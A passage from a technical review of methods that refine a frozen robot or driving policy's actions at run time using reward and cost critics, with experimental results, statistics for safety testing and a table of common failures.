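In Tarasov and Katzschmann's timings, processing 32 candidates took barely longer than processing one. Best-of-N is therefore a sensible baseline on a machine with spare parallel capacity, especially if the critic's gradients look unreliable.

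On a harder set of 25 goal-reaching robot tasks, Q-Guided Flow beat the other gradient methods in four of the five groups, but guidance computed at the partly generated action did better in the easiest group. Increasing the networks from 0.8 to 3.2 million weights almost quadrupled Q-Guided Flow's success rate on the three-cube tasks, while a competing trained policy did not improve. At 12.7 million weights both overfitted, and the trained policy could no longer complete the tasks.

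### High predicted value, poor results

Zhou and colleagues also compared the critic's scores for the actions each method produced. In a clear case of critic exploitation, using the gradient at the half-formed action gave the highest predicted values, above even best-of-N selection, but a success rate nine points below that of Q-Guided Flow. Its actions were also the furthest from any in the recorded data.

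A rising critic score during refinement is therefore weak evidence of improvement. The distance from the refined action to the nearest recorded action is a useful second measurement, and computing it requires no new driving data. The same check makes sense for a cost critic, where an unusually low predicted cost far from the data would be a warning sign.

Increasing the guidance strength helped at first in most environments, but too much guidance pushed actions away from the data and lowered success. The best strength ranged from 0.02 on the puzzles to 0.12 in the scene tasks, and using a value from another task could easily cancel the benefit.

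The critic's quality mattered more than the policy's. Zhou and colleagues trained critics on all, half or a quarter of the data while keeping the policy the same, and success fell on some tasks as the critic's data shrank. When they instead reduced the policy's data and kept the critic trained on all the data, success stayed about the same. If only a limited amount of new data can be collected, it is probably best used to train the critic.

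The type of critic also affects the results. The main experiments used in-sample learning, but an ensemble of ten critics whose training targets included a policy's own actions gave much better results. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' weak results for in-sample critics.

### Keeping the correction close to the policy's actions

*RetraQ* goes back to correcting the finished action, but uses the flow policy to keep the corrected action close to familiar actions. For example, suppose a robot carries a tray with both hands, and the hands stay the same distance apart in every recorded action. The critic is trained on data where the hands move in step, but has no data where they move apart, so its slope in that second direction is essentially arbitrary.

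The paper shows that if the recorded actions deviate from the pattern by at most 0.01, two critics' values can be within 0.05 of each other at every recorded action while their slopes differ by 5. More data of the same kind would not rule out an error this large.

The remedy relies on the policy's ability to clean up noise. RetraQ scales an action by 0.9, treats the result as a half-formed action at p = 0.9, and lets the velocity finish it in one step:

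R(s, a) = 0.9 a + 0.1 v(s, 0.9 a, 0.9)

In the throttle example, an ideal velocity would turn 0.7 into 0.615 and 0.9 into 0.985, so R pulls each throttle towards the nearest recorded one. RetraQ first multiplies the critic's gradient by the matrix of R's slopes, which shrinks the components that lead away from familiar actions. It then takes a step along this modified gradient and applies R to the new action to pull it back towards familiar actions.

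In a test problem with 16 controls and a known pattern, plain gradient steps raised the predicted score to 1.50 while the true score fell to -16.8. Filtering only the gradient gave a predicted score of 0.68 and a true score of -0.58. Applying R at the end kept the predicted and true scores within 0.07 of each other. The filter weakens as the number of controls grows. With up to 32 controls, it removed more than 90% of the unwanted component at all but the highest noise-reduction setting. With 512 controls, it removed at most 16%. Policies that output long sequences of actions can easily have that many controls.

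In the robot experiment, a two-armed robot had to plug in a phone charger. To learn how small changes affect the outcome, the researchers repeatedly brought the robot to the same critical state, varied its next actions and let the unchanged policy finish. They trained each critic on 270 such runs. With the policy's weights still fixed, its success rate rose from 55.0% to 76.7% with one critic and 73.3% with another, in 60 trials each. The best competing correction reached 63.3% and 66.7%, respectively. The increase from 55.0% to 76.7% is statistically significant, but the lead over the competing correction is not.

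RetraQ keeps actions close to the policy's original choice, which also limits what it can correct. In the example, starting from a throttle of 1.0, the filter would multiply the gradient by about 0.02, and R would then undo most of any remaining movement. RetraQ could hardly ever switch to 0.6, which Q-Guided Flow does easily. If the only safe action is a different kind of manoeuvre, a correction that stays near the original action will not find it.

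### When the predicted action is an average

Early in generation, Q-Guided Flow's predicted action x̂ is roughly the average of all the actions x could still become. This is a weakness because the critic may have no data for that average, as with 0.8 in the throttle example.

*QPILOTS* (Ruan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers two versions of guidance during generation. The simpler one uses the same one-step prediction as Q-Guided Flow. The other trains an extra network to draw several possible finished actions from x, then averages the exponentials of their critic scores and follows the gradient of the logarithm of that average. The critic then scores throttles near 0.6 and 1.0 instead of 0.8, and those with higher scores get more weight.

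Both versions keep the chain-rule factor that Zhou and colleagues drop, but rescale the gradient to a fixed fraction of the velocity's length. The rescaling probably explains why the factor can be useful here, since Zhou and colleagues found that most of its harm disappeared when they let it change the gradient's direction but not its size.

On 50 OGBench tasks, the two versions of *QPILOTS* reached average success rates of 89% and 90%, against 85% for the best earlier method. However, they reached these rates after online practice, during which *QPILOTS* continued to train the underlying policy as well as the critic. After training on recorded data alone, their success rates were 44% and 48%.

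A second experiment froze π0.5, a robot model with about three billion weights, and trained only the critic, over 500,000 steps of practice on six simulated tasks. The original model completed these tasks 5 to 50% of the time. The simpler version improved on the original model in all six tasks and was the best method in five. The version with the extra network did no better overall, perhaps because that network's training data covered only a small part of the data used to train π0.5. Ruan and colleagues had to tune the guidance strength for each task.

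### Putting the cost limit into the generator

Q-Guided Flow, RetraQ and QPILOTS use only reward critics. One could subtract a cost critic's gradient at x̂ in the same way, but averaging is a bigger problem for cost than for reward. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. If x̂ averages these two actions, it points straight at the obstacle and has a high predicted cost, even though both finished actions are safe. Testing against the cost limit therefore makes sense only for the finished action.

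In *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues give a diffusion model a cost limit as an extra input instead of using cost gradients. During training, the model learns what plans within that limit look like. At run time, the operator enters the desired limit and the model generates a short plan of future states and actions. The agent carries out the first few actions, and then the model plans again.

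To strengthen the effect of the limit, the model makes two predictions at each generation step, one with the limit as input and one without. It then combines them as

(1 + w) × prediction with limit - w × prediction without limit

Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the shift that the limit causes in the prediction. For example, if the prediction is -0.2 with the limit and 0.1 without it, setting w = 1 gives -0.5. The gradient of a learned reward predictor then moves the plan towards higher reward.

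The method uses gradients for reward and conditioning for cost because a cost limit is either met or not, so it has no useful slope within the allowed region. Chen and colleagues also found that cost predictions for half-formed plans correlated weakly and inconsistently with the true costs. When they swapped the roles, costs were 1.11 to 9.38 times the limit across the five tasks they tried, compared with 0.03 to 0.63 times with the original arrangement.

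Reward gradients can still lead to unsafe plans, because recorded runs with high rewards often have high costs too. Chen and colleagues therefore lower the training reward of every plan that incurs any cost in its first few steps, which the agent will carry out before planning again. They subtract enough that even the best of these plans scores below the worst plan with a cost-free start. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a plan of 32 steps, the deduction would have to exceed 27.5.

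On 38 simulated tasks with a cost limit of 10, the method's average cost met the limit on 36. On the other two, its average cost was 2.74 and 4.56 times the limit. The best competing method met the limit on 27 tasks. Among the methods that met the limit, this one had the highest reward on 21 tasks. It sometimes met the limit but achieved very little. On both car-and-button tasks, its reward was slightly below zero on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

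The same model also adapted when the limit changed from 1 to 3 to 10 within an episode. But it must be trained with the limit as an input from the start, so the method cannot be added to an approved policy that has no such input. It also makes only 2.1 decisions per second on a high-end graphics card, while Han and Feng's car needs 20.

A simpler approach for a frozen flow policy is to generate several finished actions, discard those whose predicted cost exceeds the limit, and execute the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If a tenth of the policy's actions are acceptable, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 independent candidates is acceptable. The controller needs a fallback for the other 19% of cases, when none is.

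### Choosing from a list

With discrete actions, the critics can often score every option. If a car can only move one lane left, stay in its lane or move one lane right, the controller can rule out the options whose predicted cost exceeds the limit and choose among the rest.

Reweighting is a gentler alternative that keeps some of the frozen policy's preferences. Hossain and colleagues combine the policy's probabilities π with those of a second network ρ that represents the new objective:

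new probability of a ∝ π(a)^α × ρ(a)^(1 - α)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the frozen policy's weight. Suppose the frozen policy gives changing left a probability of 0.6, staying 0.4 and changing right 0, while the second network gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. With α = 0.5, the combined probabilities are 1/3 for changing left and 2/3 for staying. With α = 0.9, changing left is slightly more likely than staying, at 0.55.

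The policy never chooses changing right, so that action's probability stays at zero for any α above zero. This protects against strange outputs from the second network, but reweighting also cannot make a policy brake if the policy gives braking a probability of zero.

Hossain and colleagues state the rule for finite lists of actions, but all their experiments use continuous actions and none has a cost limit. When both networks output normal distributions over continuous actions, the rule becomes an average that gives more weight to the network with the smaller standard deviation. If the policy proposes a throttle of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the second network proposes 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the combined throttle at α = 0.5 is 0.74.

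This helps when the second network is bad and its uncertainty is high. With a completely random second network, the combination earned an average return of 1,500 in simulated locomotion, close to the frozen policy's 1,411, while a plain average of the two networks earned 164. But a damaged network can still have low uncertainty. When Hossain and colleagues added noise to a trained second network's weights, the combination earned only 640, less than half of what the frozen policy earned alone.

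Even a properly trained second network gave mixed results. Across 12 combinations of environment and objective, reweighting helped in four, made no clear difference in five and hurt in three. With policies trained on partly expert data, it hurt in eight of nine cases at most settings, and in all nine at α = 0.9. On one walking task, the frozen policy scored 4,920, but the combined policy scored 78 at α = 0.9 because the robot fell early. Small changes to each action can destabilise a gait, so a high weight on the original policy does not guarantee similar behaviour.

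### Language models

A language model also chooses from a list at each step. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats safe text generation as a CMDP and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

InferenceGuard keeps a running budget of the kind described earlier and updates it after each token. It gives the answer a very large penalty once the budget runs out. A separate model can score partial answers for safety, and a small critic uses the language model's internal activations to predict how an answer will turn out. A search then extends several candidate answers in parallel and keeps the best ones, so the system never needs a gradient with respect to a token.

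Ji and colleagues chose this over a Lagrangian penalty because the penalty's weight is hard to tune and standard training methods need gradients through the language model. The budget also applies to each answer, not just on average.

Such a budget is easier to enforce in text generation than in driving, because the result of adding a token is known exactly and the system can discard a bad continuation before anyone reads it. In driving, the system must carry out an action to observe its result, and it cannot undo the action afterward.

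InferenceGuard produced safe answers 91.04% of the time with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% of the time with Beaver-7B-v3, which already had it. The "almost surely" in the title refers to a theorem about an ideal solution, which stays within the budget with probability one. The practical system uses an imperfect critic to rank a limited number of candidate continuations, and it cannot select a safe one if the language model generates none.

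## What experiments have measured

Isolating the effect of refinement requires running the same fixed policy with and without it and changing nothing else. Some of the main experiments do not quite do this, so part of the reported benefit may come from training. All the results below come from simulators, even where a simulator stands in for the "real world".

### One gradient step on a reward critic

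The simplest experiment involves no safety cost. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) investigated why policies trained on recorded data often perform worse than expected. On six tasks, they let such policies continue learning through practice and compared their actions with an expert's. The difference from the expert's actions often stayed flat in recorded states but fell in the states that the policy itself visited. They concluded that these policies struggle mainly in unfamiliar states.

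A critic may still point in a useful direction there, so they adjusted each action once at run time:

a ← a + α_r ∇_a Q_r(s, a)

This step, called on-the-fly policy extraction, takes one extra line of code and leaves both the policy and the critic unchanged. The experiments covered eight tasks, including mazes for a four-legged robot, kitchen chores for a robot arm, and walking and running, with eight training runs per task. On many of these tasks, the step outperformed both the unadjusted policy and a method that picks the best of 16 sampled actions, often by a wide margin. The paper reports these results only in a plot, without exact numbers.

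This comparison isolates the run-time step, but the starting policies were weak. They had learned by weighted imitation, which copies recorded actions and favours those that the critic rates highly. In the same paper, Park and colleagues also trained policies directly on the critic's gradient, with a penalty for straying from recorded actions. With the same kind of critic, this raised the average score from 99 to 191 on one running task and from 71 to 101 on another. The run-time step may therefore have used information in the critic that imitation had not, and it might add much less to a policy already trained on the critic's gradient.

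The step size also needed tuning, with chosen values ranging from 0.0003 in the kitchen environment to 1 for two of the running tasks. Part of this range reflects how steep each critic is, but the range may still help explain why Hossain and colleagues found that a similar single step hurt more often than it helped.

Park and colleagues also tested test-time training, a variant that updates the policy's weights during deployment. It keeps the critic fixed and trains the policy to choose actions with higher predicted reward in both recorded and newly visited states, with a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original. It also improved performance on many tasks, after up to 1.5 million additional updates. Unlike adjusting a single action, this training can carry over what the policy learns in one state to similar states later, but the updated policy is no longer the one that someone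 approved.

### Correcting actions with a cost critic

Zhang and colleagues call their full method the Unrolling Safety Layer. It combines a training penalty on predicted cost above the limit with the cost-only correction of each action. They report safety as the share of unsafe steps.

Experiments tested the two measures separately and together on two of the six tasks, with five training runs each. In SpeedLimit, a four-legged robot earns reward for running but must stay below a speed limit. In PathTracking, a drone follows a circular path but must stay inside a rectangle.

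| Version | SpeedLimit: unsafe steps | SpeedLimit: return | PathTracking: unsafe steps | PathTracking: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 95.3% | 1,382 | 24.2% | 244.8 |
| Correction alone | 38.9% | 989 | 0.62% | 211.9 |
| Constrained training alone | 5.1% | 1,016 | 0.49% | 242.3 |
| Both | 0.63% | 966 | 0.09% | 241.7 |

On SpeedLimit, correction alone left the robot speeding more than a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the policy, which had learned only to run fast and so proposed actions far from any good safe one. Speed also builds up over many time steps, so a correction that starts once the robot is already fast may come too late. After constrained training, the policy's actions needed little correction, and five correction steps were enough to meet the limit in most decisions.

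On PathTracking, correction alone was nearly as safe as constrained training, but it lowered the return by 13%, compared with 1% for constrained training. This is the expected weakness of following only the cost gradient. (The paper's main results put the uncorrected drone at 48.4% unsafe steps, exactly double the figure here. The ranking of the versions is the same on either scale, but the true rates are uncertain.)

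In these versions, the correction also ran during training, so none of them is a finished policy with a correction added later. The agent carried out the corrected actions, and both critics learned from the results. With correction alone, this reduced unsafe steps during SpeedLimit training from 62.6% to 13.3%. Critics trained only on a frozen policy's drives would lack experience of corrected actions, so the same correction could do worse on a frozen policy.

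The full method also did well against Lagrangian training, which adjusts the penalty on cost as the policy learns:

| Task | No constraint | Lagrangian training | Unrolling Safety Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | 95.3% | 27.2% | 0.6% |
| Balancing a pole | 12.9% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| PathTracking | 48.4% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Pushing a cube past an obstacle | 12.6% | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8% | 1.9% | 0.9% |

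Much of this advantage comes from training rather than the correction. On SpeedLimit, replacing the adjustable penalty with Zhang and colleagues' fixed one reduced unsafe steps from 27.2% to 5.1%, and adding the correction reduced them to 0.6%. In the driving task, a Lagrangian method with a separate penalty for each state had slightly fewer unsafe steps than the full method, 0.7%, but a slightly lower return.

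### Both critics on a navigation task

Han and Feng come closer to isolating the effect of refinement. In PointGoal2, a simulated robot has to reach a target while avoiding hazard zones and movable objects, with a cost limit of 10. They trained on 2,048 variants of the simulator and tested on 64 new ones, with ten random seeds each. The test variants changed the robot's mass, damping and motor gearing, sometimes beyond the ranges used in training. At the hardest level, the mass varied from 0.4 to 2 times its default, compared with 0.5 to 1.5 times in training.

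| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained under default physics only | 91.4 ± 7.3 | 29.6 ± 3.7 |
| Trained under varied physics with the encoder | 54.2 ± 8.7 | 10.1 ± 1.5 |
| The same, with refinement | 49.6 ± 8.5 | 8.9 ± 0.9 |

Refinement accounts for 1.3 of the 20.8 total drop in cost, or about 6%. The rest comes from the policy that uses the encoder, the network that estimates how the robot currently responds. A policy trained with varied physics but no encoder had a cost of 35.9, so varied physics alone does not explain the improvement.

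If the ± values are standard deviations over ten seeds, the difference of 1.3 is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The loss of 4.6 in reward would then be only 1.2 times its standard error and could easily be chance. If the ± values are instead margins of error for the averages, neither difference can be distinguished from noise.

Refinement brought the average cost below the limit, but the encoder policy had exceeded it by only 0.1. Training that policy with a slightly lower limit might have achieved the same thing without extra computation at run time, but Han and Feng did not test this. They also tested refinement only as a whole, so the results do not separate the effects of the reward step, the upper-tail cost and the blend with the nominal action.

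The averages may understate the benefit of refinement at the start of deployment. Without refinement, the policy's cost began above the limit and fell gradually as the encoder's estimate improved. With refinement, the cost stayed below the limit throughout, and the average cost stayed below it at all three levels of change in the physics. A small average improvement would be worthwhile if it prevents accidents in the first few runs.

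The comparison with other training methods provides less evidence about the effect of refinement. SPiDR, which trains a policy against a pessimistic estimate of its cost, reached a cost of 11.2 and a reward of 43.4. The complete system had a lower cost and a higher reward, but so did the encoder policy without refinement.

### Both critics on the driving task

For the car in traffic, the cost limit is 20. Han and Feng report the cost in the training simulator and after the change in brakes, tyres and other physics:

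| Method | Cost in training | Cost after the change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default physics only | 19.3 | 31.0 | 284 |
| Adversarial training | 21.0 | 27.8 | 366 |
| Varied physics | 15.4 | 21.6 | 405 |
| SPiDR | 15.6 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Encoder and refinement | 14.0 | 16.8 | 365 |

The system with refinement has the lowest cost and is well within the limit. But the table does not include a version with the encoder but without refinement, so it cannot show how much refinement helped. Almost all of the difference in cost between SPiDR and the refined system was already present in the training simulator. SPiDR's cost was 1.6 higher there and 1.7 higher after the physics changed, as both costs rose by about 3.

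The rewards vary too much to rank the methods with confidence. Reported spreads range from 161 for the refined system to 276 for the policy trained under default physics.

The experiment also measured how smoothly the car drove. The average jerk was 2.9 after the change in physics and 3.0 in training, so it shows no sign of the switching between throttles in the earlier worked example. Blending may have helped, although an average could hide a few abrupt jumps. With the whole system running, the car's speed varied about half as much as that of the vehicle ahead, compared with 92% as much under a standard model of human driving.

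### A safety module for frozen robot policies

*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, adds a safety module to frozen policies. The module has no reward critic. To preserve performance, it stays close to the policy's own action, which makes sense only if the policy is already good at its task.

The safety critic has two outputs, or heads. One estimates the risk of a collision, and the other adds up milder danger over the coming steps, such as heading towards a nearby obstacle. Its inputs are mainly a few geometric measurements, including the direction of the nearest obstacle and the speed of approach. At each step the module works as follows:

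1. If the robot is not moving towards the nearest obstacle, it carries out the policy's action.
2. If the obstacle is very close and the collision risk is high, a separate recovery network takes over.
3. If the predicted danger is more moderate, or two copies of the critic disagree, the module samples 64 or 96 actions near the policy's own. It keeps those with a lower collision risk and improves the best four with eight gradient steps. The robot carries out the result only if the predicted risk has fallen by a small minimum amount.

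Chen and Nan tested the module in two mazes and on two robot-arm tasks:

| Task | Runs with a collision, without and with the module | Task success, without and with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 58.7%, 29.0% | 94.0%, 94.3% |
| Large maze | 65.3%, 41.3% | 82.0%, 81.3% |
| Reaching between two plates | 70%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Carrying an object over a wall | 94.0%, 13.3% | 90.0%, 95.3% |

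Collisions fell in all four tasks with almost no loss of success. In the wall task, the frozen policy sometimes got stuck against the wall until time ran out. Over 150 pairs of runs from identical starting positions, the module turned eight failures into successes and caused no new failures.

Chen and Nan's perfect result for reaching conflicts with their clearance figure as printed. They count a distance of 20 millimetres or less as a collision, but report an average minimum clearance of 13.2 millimetres with the module on. By that definition, a typical run would contain a collision. They may have measured clearance from a different reference point.

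Gradient correction is only one part of the module, and recovery does much of the work. In the wall task, the recovery network alone cut the share of steps in collision from 26.8% to 3.3%, and adding the correction lowered it to 0.5%. In the mazes, a separate set of runs compared the parts:

| Maze | No module | Correction only | Recovery only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 62.3% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 30.7% |
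| Large | 63.3% | 46.3% | 51.0% | 40.3% |

The correction, which includes both random sampling and gradient steps, helps more in the large maze, where long, narrow corridors leave more time to change course before an emergency. No experiment tests the two parts separately, so the contribution of the gradient steps is unknown.

A simple rule without a learned critic samples actions near the policy's own and scores them by progress towards the goal, distance from the walls and closeness to the original action. It also reduced the share of runs with a collision, to 39.0% in the medium maze and 50.3% in the large one, which is nearly two thirds of the full module's improvement. Where obstacle distances are available, a learned critic should have to outperform a rule like this.

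The module also helped in situations it had not been trained on. When Chen and Nan added a wall to the large maze, the module reduced the share of runs with a collision from 70% to 44% without retraining. When they pushed the robot towards danger for five steps at a time, the reduction was smaller, from 78% to 66%. The module could not override the push and could only act afterwards.

The policy stayed frozen while the critic trained, first on recordings that included deliberate collisions and then through 100,000 to 200,000 steps of practice with the module running. The critic's training targets used the action that the module would choose in the next state. This addresses the mismatch in Han and Feng's critics, which predict the future under the unrefined policy. On a real robot, however, the practice steps would involve real collisions.

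When the module prevents a collision, the data show a dangerous state followed by no harm, so the critic may also learn to rate that state as safe. Chen and Nan acknowledge this risk. They also note that each robot-arm result comes from a single training run, so the difference between 3.3% and 0.5% in the wall task could be due to chance in training.

### Run times

With a maximum of 20 steps, the Unrolling Safety Layer takes 2.5 milliseconds per decision, about five times as long as its policy alone. Han and Feng's loop takes 3.5 milliseconds for 5 steps and 9.2 for 15. The ratio to the policy's own time is far higher for their loop, mainly because their policy is so fast, but the two methods differ much less in absolute time.

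An extra step therefore takes about 0.1 milliseconds in the first system and 0.6 in the second, even though Han and Feng used a newer graphics card. Each of their steps needs gradients from both the reward critic and the cost critic, and those critics evaluate 32 quantiles at a time. A cost-only correction with ordinary critics takes much less time.

The Unrolling Safety Layer and Han and Feng's method are both fast enough for their tasks. The Unrolling Safety Layer could make 400 decisions a second. Han and Feng's complete calculation, including the encoder, takes about 20% of the time between decisions even with 15 steps. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and the step sizes and distance penalty don't affect it.

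Chen and Nan give no timings, but they describe the combination of sampling and gradient steps as the main bottleneck for real-time use. They suggest training a small network to imitate the correction, or starting each search from the best actions found in the previous one.

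## Testing a refined policy and recognising failure

Han and Feng tested refinement only as a whole. Separating the effects of the cost steps, the reward steps and mere disturbance takes five versions of the controller, called arms, with the same fixed policy and critics:

1. The policy alone.
2. Reward steps only.
3. Cost steps only.
4. Both kinds of step.
5. Random changes of the same size as the full refinement's.

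Every arm except the policy alone changes the action only when the nominal action's predicted cost exceeds the limit, so these arms differ only in how they change it.

A quick first check is to set the limit so high that every action passes. Refinement should then reproduce the policy's own drives exactly for each seed, and any difference points to a bug.

### Comparing the arms

If cost steps alone give the same cost and return as both kinds together, the reward critic is unnecessary at run time. If reward steps alone don't raise the return, the reward critic's slope is probably of little use in the states where refinement acts.

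The random arm is included because even uninformed changes can reduce cost. Suppose the policy proposes a throttle of 0.8 and the loop would move it by 0.42. A random change of that size gives 0.38 or, after clipping, 1. Under the earlier cost formula, 2 + 10a, the costs are 5.8 and 12, so the average falls from the nominal 10 to 8.9 with no contribution from the critics. For a car, an even stricter control is to lower the throttle by a constant equal to the average correction.

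The random arm matches the size of the refinement loop's changes by running the loop in its own current state, recording how far the loop would have moved the action, and moving the action that far in a random direction. *G2MAF* includes random and shuffled changes of matched size but tests them in separate batches of episodes, so differences between the batches may affect the comparison.

All arms of the comparison should face the same traffic. In Han and Feng's simulator, the first vehicle replays a recorded drive and the second follows it using a fixed formula, so neither reacts to the test car. The random changes need their own random number generator, because sharing one with the simulation could alter the rest of the run.

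Matching greatly reduces the number of drives needed. If costs have a standard deviation of 4 in each arm and a correlation of 0.8 between arms, the difference between two arms has a standard deviation of 2.5 on matched drives and 5.7 on unmatched ones. Matching then gives the same precision with a fifth of the drives.

Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. In Chen and Nan's wall task, all eight changes in outcome were from failure to success. If the safety module had no effect, all eight would go the same way only 0.8% of the time. A standard test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.08, which most researchers would not count as significant.

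Step sizes need to be tuned on episodes that aren't in the final comparison. *G2MAF* reports results with the best step size for each of 24 combinations of task and data quality, and finds a gain in 20. With step sizes chosen on other tasks, it finds a gain in 18.

### Measuring outcomes

The critics' predictions cannot show whether refinement worked, because refinement chooses actions for which those predictions are good. In a repeat of the *G2MAF* experiments, the predicted value rose in all 24 combinations, but the actual return rose in only 22. The assessment also depends on which outcome is measured. In one small battle game, the refined team won 50.0% of its battles, compared with 66.7% without refinement.

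One system can have a lower average cost than another but violations in a larger share of its runs. In Chen and Nan's large maze, the simple rule without a learned critic averaged 7.6 collisions per run and their module averaged 10.6, but the rule had collisions in more of its runs. They also report how often the robot completes the task without a collision, a measure on which a robot that stays safe by doing nothing scores zero. In the wall task, this share rose from 6% to 82%.

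### How many episodes

The earlier calculation with 59 simulated cars also works for episodes. If n independent episodes contain no violation, the largest violation rate p still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 - p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 episodes without a violation, p is 0.99%. The test therefore cannot rule out a violation in about one drive in a hundred.

Showing that the violation rate is below one in 10,000 takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999), or 29,956 episodes without a violation. Allowing one violation raises the number to about 47,400, and allowing two raises it to about 63,000. Testers have to choose the plan in advance, because extending a failed test until it passes gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

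A system that meets the limit can still fail this test. If its true violation rate is one in 20,000 episodes, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 episodes without a violation. If the rate is one in 100,000, the chance is 74%. At a minute per drive, the test takes about 500 hours, which is practical in a simulator but much harder on a road.

The formula also assumes independent episodes. Han and Feng used ten seeds on each of 64 simulated variants. If all 640 runs were independent and none had a violation, the upper limit would be 0.47%. But if violations depend mainly on the variant, for example because some cars have weak brakes, the sample is closer to 64 independent cases, and up to 4.6% of variants could be unsafe.

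The cost limit d applies to an average, which needs a different calculation. With a measured average of 18, a limit of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, it takes 68 drives to be 95% confident that the true average is below the limit. This calculation is unreliable if a few rare drives account for most of the cost. If one drive in a hundred costs 2,000 and the rest cost nothing, a sample of 68 drives will include no costly drives about half the time, giving a measured average of zero.

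### Changing the dynamics and the limit

In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) trained walking robots on flat ground and tested them on rough ground, on slippery ground, and with a weight on the torso or one calf. They made each change more severe step by step. Plotting the results against severity shows where a method stops working, which an average over all conditions would hide. For the car, one could lower the braking force in steps from 100% to 20% of its default, then do the same for tyre grip, and finally lower both together.

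In Han and Feng's navigation task, each of the three levels of change alters several physical properties together, so the results cannot show which property raises the cost. Their method also assumes that conditions stay fixed during deployment, and Han and Feng leave a sudden change from dry to icy pavement for future work. A test should include drives in which the grip drops partway through.

The five arms should then run again at several cost limits, such as 10, 15, 20 and 25, with all other settings unchanged. Han and Feng used only one limit per task. If refinement works, the measured cost should fall as the limit becomes stricter. If the cost stays the same and the loop rarely acts, the critic probably underestimates the cost. If the loop acts almost all the time, it may lack the steps or the range to make a useful correction.

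### Common failures

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted value rises while real return falls | Critic exploitation | Take smaller steps, retrain the critics on refined actions |
| The predicted cost is over the limit when the loop ends | Too few steps, reward steps that cancel cost steps, or no acceptable action | Adjust the loop, or use the fallback if no action is acceptable |
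| Actions alternate between control steps | The loop switches on and off around the limit | Use separate thresholds for starting and stopping |
| The agent stops near a hazard | Each correction cancels the policy's movement | Detect the lack of progress, hand over to a recovery policy |
| The agent reaches states the critics never saw | Small changes add up over time | Retrain on refined drives, monitor the distance from the training data |
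| The correction hardly moves the action | A local optimum or a flat cost surface | Start from several actions, or sample before taking gradient steps |
| The loop misses its deadline | Slow hardware or occasional delays | Set a time limit, keep a fallback action ready |

### Wrong directions and unmet limits

In the phone-charger experiment in *RetraQ*, one competing correction method lowered the robot's success rate from 55% to 0% when it used one of the two critics. All the methods changed actions by the same median amount, so limiting the size of each change does not prevent this failure.

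Running the test at several step sizes can help locate the problem. If real return rises and then falls while the predicted value keeps rising, the step size should stay below the one at which real return peaks. If even the smallest steps reduce the return, the critic's slope is probably wrong. *G2MAF* describes a more direct way to check the critic, by restoring 64 simulator states per task setting and comparing the policy's action with 14 random alternatives of similar size. The critic should rank these actions in roughly the same order as their real returns.

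When the loop ends above the limit, the predicted cost after each pass helps identify the cause. If the cost is still falling, the loop needs more or larger steps. If it has levelled off while the action is well inside its allowed range, the reward steps may be cancelling the cost steps, as in the earlier example that settled at a throttle of 0.433. If the action is at the edge of its range, there may be no acceptable action. For a single control, engineers can check this by scoring a fine grid of actions in the logged state. These diagnoses follow from how the loop works. Han and Feng do not report how often it ends above the limit.

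### Alternating actions and standstills

In the earlier example with the larger cost step, a nominal throttle of 0.40 passed unchanged, while 0.41 became 0.146. Refinement could instead start when the nominal action's predicted cost exceeds 6 and continue until that cost falls below 5.5. Once refinement had started, a nominal throttle of 0.40 would become 0.14, so the car would no longer jump between the nominal and reduced throttles. It would drive more slowly than necessary, but a line search towards the nominal action can correct this.

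Chen and Nan use the same principle for their recovery network. In the mazes, it takes over at a distance of 0.25 from an obstacle and returns control at 0.35, or after at most 20 steps. Their experiments do not isolate the effect of these thresholds.

An agent that stops moving can appear safe even though it fails its task. Han and Feng report that SPiDR, the pessimistically trained comparison method, sometimes stops the agent completely, which lowers both cost and reward. In Chen and Nan's wall task, Recovery RL reduced collisions to 6% of runs at the threshold used in training, but never completed the task. With a higher threshold, it succeeded in 92% of runs but collided in 97%.

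Refinement could cause a standstill if the policy keeps proposing to move towards a hazard and each correction cancels the movement. The state then barely changes, so the same thing happens at the next step. A timer that detects a lack of progress can hand control to a recovery policy that can move away from the hazard.

The recovery policy can get stuck too. Chen and Nan had to add a small upward push to its training, because otherwise the robot's hand could stall in front of the wall. They also changed the module to detect an approach from the direction of the commanded action instead of the measured motion, because a hand pressed against the wall has almost no speed.

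### Drift in visited states

Even if refinement is limited to small changes in each action, the car's state can drift far from the original drive. Full throttle accelerates Han and Feng's default car at about 5 metres per second squared (5,000 newtons on 1,000 kilograms). If refinement lowers the throttle by 0.02 for ten seconds and the policy does not compensate, the car ends up 1 metre per second slower and 5 metres further back, enough to change a 10-metre gap by half.

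The policy may be less reliable in the new states, as it was in Park and colleagues' experiments, and the critics may be too. Even so, Alfarra and colleagues recovered part of the performance lost to changed conditions by updating a policy's weights during deployment to raise the value predicted by a frozen critic. They warn that this can become unstable under severe changes. Because they updated the policy's weights rather than adjusting its actions, their results are only indirect evidence about refinement.

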